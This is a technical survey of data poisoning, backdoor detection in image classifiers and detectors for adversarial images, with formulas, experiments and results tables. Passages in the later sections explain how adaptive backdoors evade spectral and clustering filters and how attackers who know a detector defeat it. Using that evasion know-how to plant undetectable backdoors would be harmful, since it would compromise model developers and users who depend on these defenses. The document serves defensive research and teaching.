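The 2017 analysis by Diakonikolas and colleagues requires about $d/\rho^2$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 1% of the data is poisoned, this is 31 million CIFAR-10-sized images or 1.5 billion ImageNet-sized images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300.

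With too few samples, even clean data can by chance vary much more in some directions than in others. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $n$ clean samples in $d$ dimensions is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, which is 4 when $n$ equals $d$.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) shows what happens when a filter doesn't account for this. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, 10% of them poisoned, averaging all the points without filtering gave an error of 2.47, while the standard spectral filter gave an error of 13.49. The filter's cut-off is about 1.7 at this level of poisoning, well below the 4 expected from clean data, so it can keep deleting good points after all the poisoned ones are gone.

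Raising the filter's cut-off to $(1+\sqrt{d/n}+t/\sqrt{n})^2$, where $t$ is a safety margin, reduced the error to 1.07, about as good as averaging the clean points alone. With only 200 points, the errors were 2.74 for the plain average, 17.06 for the standard filter and 1.69 for the corrected filter.

But a higher cut-off also lets more poison through. Suppose the poisoned images are ordinary images plus a common shift of length $s$. The variance along the shift is then $1+\beta$, where $\beta = \rho(1-\rho)s^2$. Statisticians call this extra variance a spike. Bandeira and colleagues give the condition for seeing it in the top eigenvalue when $d$ and $n$ are both large:

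$$\beta > \sqrt{d/n}$$

Below this threshold, known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, the top eigenvalue is the same as it would be without the spike, and the top eigenvector gives no information about the direction of the shift. Above the threshold, the eigenvector is only partly aligned with the shift, and a larger spike improves the alignment.

For an ImageNet class with 1,300 images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 10.8. If 1% of the images are poisoned, $\beta = 0.0099\,s^2$, so all 13 poisoned images could be shifted by up to about 33 standard deviations in the same direction without showing up in the top eigenvalue. The formula describes the limit of very large datasets, so 33 is an estimate.

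The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The distance column gives the shift that would raise one image's squared length by three standard deviations if the attacker doesn't shrink the image to compensate. If the defender knew the direction of the shift, a shift of 3 would be enough in every row.

| Data, treated as Gaussian | Numbers per image ($d$) | Images ($n$) | Shift visible by distance | Shift visible in the top eigenvalue, 1% poison |
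|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | 5,000 | 15 | 8.9 |
| One ImageNet class | 150,528 | 1,300 | 41 | 33 |
| One ImageNet class, as learned features | 2,048 | 1,300 | 14 | 11 |
| All of ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.28 million | 41 | 5.9 |

For a single ImageNet class, pooling the images is only slightly better than measuring them one by one. Pooling does much better on the whole of ImageNet, but only if the attacker put the same shift into about 12,800 images. To detect 1% poison with a shift of only 3, a defender would need about 19 million images of this size.

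A better test may not help. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no method can reliably detect a spike below the threshold in this Gaussian model if the spike is equally likely to point in any direction. A defender who knows something about the direction, such as that it involves only a few pixels, may do better.

When the data form many clusters, however, *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) proves that the clusters can be detectable in principle below the spectral threshold. The paper conjectures that finding them there is computationally hard. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) repeats the conjecture and confirms that spectral methods fail below the threshold.

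Theory from 2026 is more encouraging for very large datasets. In the model of *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), every fixed spike becomes visible as $d/n$ approaches zero. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026) deals with small clusters beside a dominant one, roughly the situation with 1% poison. It warns against judging a method by its average error, since a method that put every image in the clean group would be 99% correct and find no poison. Its method can separate closer clusters than earlier methods could, but the improvement is for data with many more samples than dimensions, and a single ImageNet class has many more dimensions than samples.

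### Why a likelihood score can mislead

Instead of measuring distance, a defender could train a generative model on clean images to learn what real images look like, then reject any image to which it assigns a low probability density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail even on images that aren't hostile. They trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to CIFAR-10 images.

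In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at the centre, where every number is zero. If zero stands for average brightness, the centre is a blank grey image. At CIFAR-10 size, its log-likelihood is 1,536 above that of a typical image, or about 39 standard deviations. But random samples almost never fall near the centre, because there is so little volume there. Nearly all of them fall in a thin shell much farther out, which statisticians call the typical set.

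In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that this mismatch explains the failure. Their test rejects inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the usual value for training data. It succeeded on several of the difficult dataset pairs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that the failures are especially common when the new images are simpler than the training images, as house numbers arguably are.

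The typicality test would reject the blank grey image but probably not a careful attack. In the Gaussian model, an image's likelihood depends only on its length, so testing for typicality amounts to testing for distance, and a shift of length 3 still passes. A trained generative model is more sensitive to content, but its likelihood score still reduces thousands of numbers to one, and an attacker can change an image in many ways while keeping that score about the same.

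### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

So far the attacker has been hiding a change of a given size. Dimension may also affect how large a change is needed to fool a model.

A fixed limit per pixel allows a larger total change when an image has more pixels. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 change is $(8/255)\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an ImageNet crop.

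Concentration could also mean that a small shift is enough to make a classifier fail. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on 1% of clean images in the Gaussian model. Whatever the shape of the region of mistakes, at least half of all images are within a distance of 2.33 of it, and at least 99% are within 4.65. These figures follow from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that a half-space has the fewest points near it of any region with the same probability. The distances don't depend on $d$, while the length of an image grows with $\sqrt{d}$. At ImageNet size, an attacker could therefore cause a mistake on half of all images by moving them at most 0.6% of their length.

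In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied the task of telling apart two concentric spheres in a high dimension $d$. They proved that if a model misclassifies even a small constant fraction of a sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, proves a related result for images spread over a sphere or a cube. An image from a sufficiently spread-out class will probably either be misclassified or be close to an image that the classifier labels differently. The guarantee gets weaker as the class becomes more tightly packed.

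Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument to many other distributions, and to training data, in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Suppose a learning algorithm trained on $m$ random examples has a non-negligible chance of some failure, such as misclassifying a particular image. An attacker can make this failure almost certain by replacing roughly $\sqrt{m}$ of the examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 images, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 224. The theorem shows that such replacements exist, but finding them may be difficult. A filter that checks each label against its image would not detect them, because their labels are correct.

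The main objection to these theorems is that natural images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels produces 150,528 numbers, but the picture can still vary in only 3,072 ways. Every ℓ2 distance between such pictures grows by a factor of 7, as does the budget, from 1.74 to 12.2, so the attacker gains nothing in relative terms. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues made this point themselves by proving that when MNIST digits are enlarged, the distance to the nearest adversarial example grows in proportion.

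In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues then tried to measure concentration in actual datasets. They found too little in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to explain how vulnerable existing classifiers were. The theorems are correct for the distributions they describe, but they don't prove that a robust image classifier is impossible. The results in *Adversarial Spheres* and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* also depend on the model already making some mistakes, although the theorem of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues does not.

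### Real images and irrelevant directions

Real images differ from the Gaussian model in ways that can help either the attacker or the defender. A few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variation between photographs. The direction of greatest variance in a clean collection may therefore run from dark to light, and a filter that deleted the extremes would remove night scenes and snow scenes. Bandeira and colleagues similarly warn about counting eigenvalues above the theoretical noise level, because noise in real data is often uneven, non-Gaussian or unknown.

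The defender could first rescale the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction. But this requires estimating the clean covariance matrix, and the attacker can corrupt that estimate too. Diakonikolas and colleagues show how to estimate the matrix robustly with about $d^2/\rho^2$ Gaussian samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1% poison and ImageNet crops, this comes to more than 200 trillion images.

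The number of pixels matters less than the number of irrelevant directions, which carry little information about the correct answer but can still affect a model's output. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the weakness of filters on IMDB reviews to such directions, whereas filters protected MNIST-1-7 well even though its images have 784 pixels. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, for linear classifiers, even a random direction can serve as a backdoor trigger if clean data leave enough directions unused.

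If clean images never vary in some direction, a defender who knows this can also spot even a tiny change there. The subspace score relies on this, but it can fail when the defender estimates the subspace from data that include clustered poison. If the defender had a trusted estimate of the clean subspace, the attacker would have to hide changes in directions that affect the model and in which clean images also vary.

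Learned features can also reduce the irrelevant variation. They represent an ImageNet crop with about 2,000 numbers instead of 150,528, and training tends to emphasize differences that matter to the classifier, possibly including those the attacker introduced. Anderson and Phillips tested their corrected methods on features from pretrained image and language models, where the data are not Gaussian and often have more dimensions than samples. The methods performed less consistently than on synthetic data but could still improve substantially on the plain average. Backdoor defenses apply the same spectral idea to features from the poisoned network itself.

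## Can backdoored images be found in a training set?

Detectors can find most backdoored images if the attacker hasn't tried to hide them from that type of detector. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can make it miss most of them. The best-known detectors use learned features, which the defender gets by first training a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned images.

### Why detectors moved from pixels to features

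Suppose an attacker adds 500 pictures of planes to the 5,000 pictures of birds in CIFAR-10, puts a small coloured mark on each plane picture and labels it "bird". The mark changes a few pixels, while the bird pictures differ from one another in nearly every pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried a spectral filter on the pixels of such datasets and found the signal too weak to detect.

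The signal is much stronger in the features. The network has to learn to label the marked planes as birds, and the mark is the best evidence for that label, so training tends to amplify it. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the class of cats, the largest singular value of the features, which measures their spread along the main direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

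*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compared clustering on raw pixels with clustering on features, using MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the pixels sorted 58.6% of the images correctly into clean and poisoned, which is worse than the 90% that flagging nothing would get right. Clustering the features sorted 99.97% correctly.

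These methods assume that the poisoned and clean images in the attacker's target class form separate groups in feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) suggests two reasons why this usually happens. One is that the trigger's signal must be strong enough to override everything else in the picture. The other is that the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its rules for recognizing the target class, so its features for the two groups need not be similar.

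### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides each class into two groups and then asks whether either group looks poisoned:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the values in its last hidden layer for every training image.
3. For each class, compress those values to 10 numbers per image with independent component analysis.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
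5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. The most reliable test was to train a second network without the suspicious cluster and let it classify the images in that cluster. If $l$ images get the label they came with and $p$ get the most common other label, the score is $l/p$, and a score below 1 indicates poison. For example, when the attacker had labelled marked 3s as 4s, the second network classified 92% of the suspicious cluster as 3s. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

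Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less compute than the retraining test. With 15% poison, a class typically split 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. Unlike the retraining test, this one requires an upper limit on the amount of poison. Neither test requires trusted images.

Chen and colleagues correctly sorted every image in a traffic-sign dataset as poisoned or clean when 15% or 33% of the target class was poisoned. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether k-means would split it by digit instead of by poison, and accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. These are large amounts of poison, though. On the traffic signs, they couldn't implant the backdoor with 10% or less.

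### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues give each image a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. They subtract the class average $\bar R$ from the image's features $R(x_i)$ and measure how far the result extends along $v$, the direction in which the class varies most:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

This is one pass of the spectral filter, applied to features. The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, removes the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times the bound in each, and retrains from scratch. The defender needs no clean images and doesn't need to know which class the attacker targeted. But filtering every class discards many clean images. With a bound of 500, the filter removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 15% of the training set, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

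The method comes with a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned fraction of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the averages of the two groups satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off along $v$ puts less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of either group on the wrong side. For 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. That is sufficient but may not be necessary.

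In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. The filter usually left fewer than 25 of them, and often none. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. The rate for a network trained without poisoned images was 1.2%.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that in practice the trigger often shows up in a direction where the features vary little, so the direction of greatest variance doesn't always separate poison from clean data. They added 125 images to a CIFAR-10 class, each with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, and the trigger then worked 62.7% of the time. After filtering with spectral signatures, it worked 83.4% of the time, because the filter had removed clean images and kept the poison.

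SPECTRE deals with this by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that those of clean images vary equally in every direction. Any direction with extra variance is then suspicious. Poisoned images can corrupt the ordinary covariance matrix, so SPECTRE whitens with the robust estimate developed by Diakonikolas and colleagues.

That estimate needs a lot of data. The features had 4,096 dimensions and each class had 5,000 images, while the theory requires about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or nearly 7 billion at 5% poison. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto their top $k$ directions. Even for $k = 50$, the formula requires a million samples, so the evidence for SPECTRE comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

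After whitening, each image $\tilde h_i$ gets a "quantum entropy" score, named after a quantity in the optimization problem it comes from:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the whitened features. If $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the features divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the top direction alone. Scoring by the top direction does poorly when a lot of poison shares a single trigger, and scoring by length does poorly when a small amount of poison is split among several triggers. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha = 4$ throughout, which did at least as well as either extreme in all three cases where they compared them.

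The defender needs no clean images but must know roughly what fraction of the data is poisoned, because SPECTRE removes 1.5 times that fraction. If it catches all the poisoned images, it also discards clean images equal to half the poisoned fraction, according to *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022). The defender can find the target class by running SPECTRE on each class and picking the one with the highest average score. This identified the right class in every experiment where the attack worked more than a third of the time.

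In a harder test, the attacker split 125 poisoned images into three groups, each marked with a different coloured pixel, then put all three pixels on the test images. SPECTRE removed 123 of the 125. It removed 37 when Hayase and colleagues whitened with the ordinary covariance matrix, and none when they skipped whitening. With 500 such images, the trigger still worked 97% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and never after filtering with SPECTRE.

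### ASSET: creating the separation

The methods so far rely on ordinary training to separate poisoned images from clean ones. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a network specifically to separate them. The defender starts with a small set of clean images, which don't need labels. Training lowers a loss on the clean set while raising the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two effects largely cancel for clean images, but nothing offsets the increase for poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss, which is used as the detection score.

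The cancellation fails when nearly all of the suspect dataset is clean, because the increase in loss dominates and clean images end up with a high loss too. Pan and colleagues therefore first run the same procedure to select the most suspicious images, then raise the loss only on those. They also set the cut-off from the distribution of the data, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poisoned fraction, although the method assumes that it is at most half.

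The ASSET paper compared its detector with seven earlier ones in 56 attack settings. The earlier detectors were inconsistent and tended to do badly when the poisoned fraction was very low (0.05%) or very high (20%). They did even worse when a network first learned from unlabelled images, which is now common. Averaged over attacks, each found less than 26% of the poison in that setting, and ASSET's average detection rate was 69.3% higher than that of the best earlier detector. When the defender fine-tuned an existing network, ASSET's rate was 33.2% higher.

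### Poison that blends in

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around their defense, because the attacker doesn't control how the network is trained. Qi and colleagues later found a way to do it by changing only the poisoned data.

An attacker can put the trigger on a set of images but give only some of them the target label, leaving the others correctly labeled. A network can't fit both groups by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, and the features of the poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training images and the full-strength trigger in the attack. In one version, each poisoned image contained a random half of the 16 pieces of a pattern, blended in at 15% opacity, and test images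 contained the whole pattern at 20%. Varying the pieces also keeps the poisoned images from clustering together.

The table compares ordinary and adaptive versions of two attacks on CIFAR-10. Every version used 150 images with the target label, and the adaptive versions added another 150 (blended attack) or 300 (patch attack) with correct labels. The last three columns give the share of those 150 target-label images that each filter removed.

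| Attack | Trigger success, no filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive blended pattern | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive triggers still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time on models retrained after SPECTRE filtering. Activation clustering missed even the ordinary blended attack, where only about 3% of the target class was poisoned.

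Both parts of the trick matter. When the attacker left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the blended poison. When the attacker used the same full trigger throughout, it found 28.0%, and the trigger worked only about half the time even without a filter. With 1,000 poisoned images, the pattern becomes common enough for the network to learn a strong signal, and the filters start to work again. When Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary using the true identity of every image, they could still see some difference between poisoned and clean images, which a better detector might be able to use.

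The separation can also disappear without this much planning. In *Just Rotate it* (2022), the trigger is a rotation of the object. Poisoned and clean images separated clearly in some training runs but not in others with a different random starting point, so spectral signatures and activation clustering worked inconsistently. *BARBIE* (2025), by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, replaces clusters and distances with a new measure of separation intended to keep working under adaptive attacks. But it tests whether a finished model has a backdoor and doesn't identify the images responsible.

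### Clean-label poison

When an image of a plane with a trigger added is labeled "bird", its features usually keep some trace of the plane. A clean-label poison is an image of a real bird with the correct label, so it may have no such trace. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the attacker hides the trigger until test time. In the paper's experiment, the spectral signature filter was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half for one pair.

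Other clean-label attacks are easier to detect, so a correct label doesn't by itself hide a backdoor from a feature-based filter. The label-consistent attack distorts pictures of the target class until they are hard to recognize, then adds a small black-and-white patch to each corner. The network comes to rely on the patches, which leaves a trace in its features. Hayase and colleagues tested nine versions of the attack with 62 to 250 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine, but in five of them, spectral signatures found at most one poisoned image.

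Targeted clean-label poisoning has no trigger, but it has a weakness that a nearest-neighbour filter can exploit. Shafahi and colleagues made a picture of a dog whose features resemble those of a fish. Its nearest neighbours in feature space may therefore be mostly fish, although its label is "dog". Deep k-NN removes any image whose label disagrees with the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score that Koh and colleagues attacked only measured distance. Packing poisoned images close together defeats a distance score, but it is less useful against Deep k-NN if $k$ is large. With $k$ set to 5,000, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, 500 poisoned images make up at most a tenth of the vote.

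Han and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against three targeted attacks, using the settings of a public benchmark. Depending on the attack, the filter found on average only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisoned images, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean. Even so, the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials after filtering, compared with 15% to 100% without a defense. The filter relies on the other labels being correct, so it is better suited to clean-label attacks than to attacks that change labels.

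### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

These methods all treat backdoored images as anomalies, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that triggers are not inherently anomalous. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to another picture then made a network trained on the modified dataset more likely to predict "cat". Photographs of cats in hats are plausible and correctly labelled, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them.

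The attacker may not need to change the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" because of the pictures already in that class. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other images makes a prediction of "deer" more likely. Robust statistics can find outliers by assuming, for example, that clean data are roughly Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, finding a trigger is the same problem as finding hats, backgrounds or any other feature.

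Every detector must assume something about the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some defenses assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal representations. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that violate this assumption. Other defenses assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. Still others assume that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones, which can fail for clean-label poison.

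Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as anything an image either has or lacks. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images that have the feature, when exactly $k$ of its training images have it and the test image isn't among them. For the output they use a measure of how firmly the network gives the image its label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is how much one more example changes this:

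$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognize that breed much better, whereas one more picture containing grass changes very little. A trigger must be strong, meaning that each added example has a large effect, because a small number of examples has to change the network's behaviour. If another feature in the dataset were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

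Measuring a feature's strength directly takes a lot of compute. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data to illustrate the measurement for a red square placed on 1% of CIFAR-10 images. Their detector instead approximates strength with less compute, finds the images that carry the strongest feature, and removes them. They prove that it identifies the backdoored images if the assumption holds, and report that it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

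The assumption fits those attacks well, but it has drawbacks. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the detector could delete the rare dog breed. The adaptive attack of Qi and colleagues might also be a problem, since its correctly labelled images reduce the effect of each additional trigger. And an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that is only the second strongest feature. The argument that such a trigger is no worse than a natural feature is less reassuring to a defender who wants to avoid both.

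### What verified examples add

A defender can replace some of these assumptions with a set of images that someone has checked. The attacker can't shift this clean set, so using it as a reference addresses the problem Steinhardt and colleagues had when poison corrupted their estimates of the class centroids. The set can be useful even if it is far too small to train a classifier on. ASSET and confusion training both rely on such a set. Confusion training deliberately mislabels some of the clean images during training, which prevents the network from learning the normal link between pictures and labels, so the images it can still fit are probably poisoned.

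SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, also uses verified poison. Its weighted vote on an image $i$, taken over the verified images $j$, is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of their features, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender doesn't have to know what fraction of the training set is poisoned. The features come from a network trained on a separate dataset, so the attacker can't influence them by poisoning this one.

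SAGE found nearly all the poison in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but backdoors were harder to find. Han and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with four clean-label backdoors. Narcissus optimizes its trigger without access to the victim's training data, and the three Wicked attacks select the images that will make the most effective poison. The table shows how often each trigger worked after filtering and retraining. FLARE, published in 2025, looks for abnormal values in all hidden layers of the network instead of only the last.

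| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |

FLARE's results look best except for accuracy on clean images, which fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%. With SAGE, that accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. SAGE therefore offers the best compromise on the Wicked attacks, but the trigger still works a quarter to nearly half of the time, which is a serious backdoor. These are the designers' own comparisons, as are those for ASSET and SPECTRE, and Han and colleagues haven't tested SAGE against an attack designed to evade it.

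The choice of verified images matters more than their number. When the clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, SAGE needed two known poisons to find most of the rest in three targeted attacks, and wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When they were drawn at random, it needed about five and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200.

Checking the images is the difficult part. Defenses that rely on trusted data typically need 100 to 1,000 clean images, and one uses 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such defenses in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of the five did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned. SAGE's 20 clean images are easier to check thoroughly than 1,000, but Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE with one of the 20 poisoned.

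## Can a detector catch adversarial images when a model is in use?

A detector can catch most adversarial images if the attacker doesn't know it is there. In the main independent tests, attackers who knew about the detector always evaded it or made it much less effective.

A detector at inference time checks one image at a time, so unlike the spectral filters, it usually can't look for a direction that many hostile images share. But the defender normally has plenty of clean images to learn from.

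### What detectors measure

The most direct method is to train a second network to tell adversarial images from clean ones, using adversarial examples that the defender generates against the classifier. In one variant, the classifier learns an extra class for adversarial images. In another, the second network takes the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input instead of the pixels.

Other detectors use density or distance in the learned features. Kernel density estimation asks how close an image's features $f(x)$ are to those of the training images $X_t$ in the class $t$ that the classifier has chosen:

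$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A low total means that the image is far from anything the classifier saw in that class. The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the features with each class average $\mu_c$, and counts a deviation more heavily in directions where clean features vary little:

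$$M(x) = \min_c \; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean features within a class. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The result is high when the neighbours are nearly all at the same distance, which tends to happen around a point where the data can vary in many directions. The idea is that an attack pushes an image off the thin surface where clean images lie and into such a region.

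In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) point out that the best-known detectors based on these last two measures also train on examples of attacks, to decide how much weight to give each layer. Such detectors often do badly on attacks that weren't in their training data. Raghuram and colleagues instead combine evidence from all the layers and set the threshold using clean images alone.

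Feature squeezing looks for disagreement after simplifying the image. The defender makes simplified copies $s_j(x)$, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing the pixels, and compares the classifier's output probabilities $F$:

$$\max_j \|F(x) - F(s_j(x))\|_1$$

With fewer colours, a clean picture of a truck should still look like a truck, but an attack that relies on fine detail may stop working.

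The last family tests stability under noise. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth and colleagues add random noise $\delta$ and measure how far it moves the classifier away from its chosen class $y$ and towards each other class $i$:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)) - (z_i(x) - z_y(x))\big]$$

The $z$ values are logits, the classifier's scores for each class before it converts them to probabilities. The detector rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any class. A related method randomly switches off units in the network (dropout) and measures how much the answers vary.

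### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and considered three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

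Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\!\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big)$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the target class pulls ahead of its nearest rival and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. A search over $c$ balances the two terms. For the perfect-knowledge attacker, they added the detector to the loss. Against kernel density estimation, for example, they added

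$$\ell_2(x') = \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ on the training set. This penalty disappears once the attacked image looks at least as ordinary as half of the training images.

Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, a network that takes the classifier's inner-layer outputs as its input, had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

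All ten detectors failed against attackers with perfect knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needed to make. The classifier with an extra class for hostile images had caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. With perfect knowledge, the attack always succeeded, and the average change needed grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

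Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One used principal components, the directions in which clean images vary, ranked from most variation to least. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusual values on the last components, which correspond mostly to border pixels. These pixels are almost always zero in real MNIST images, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

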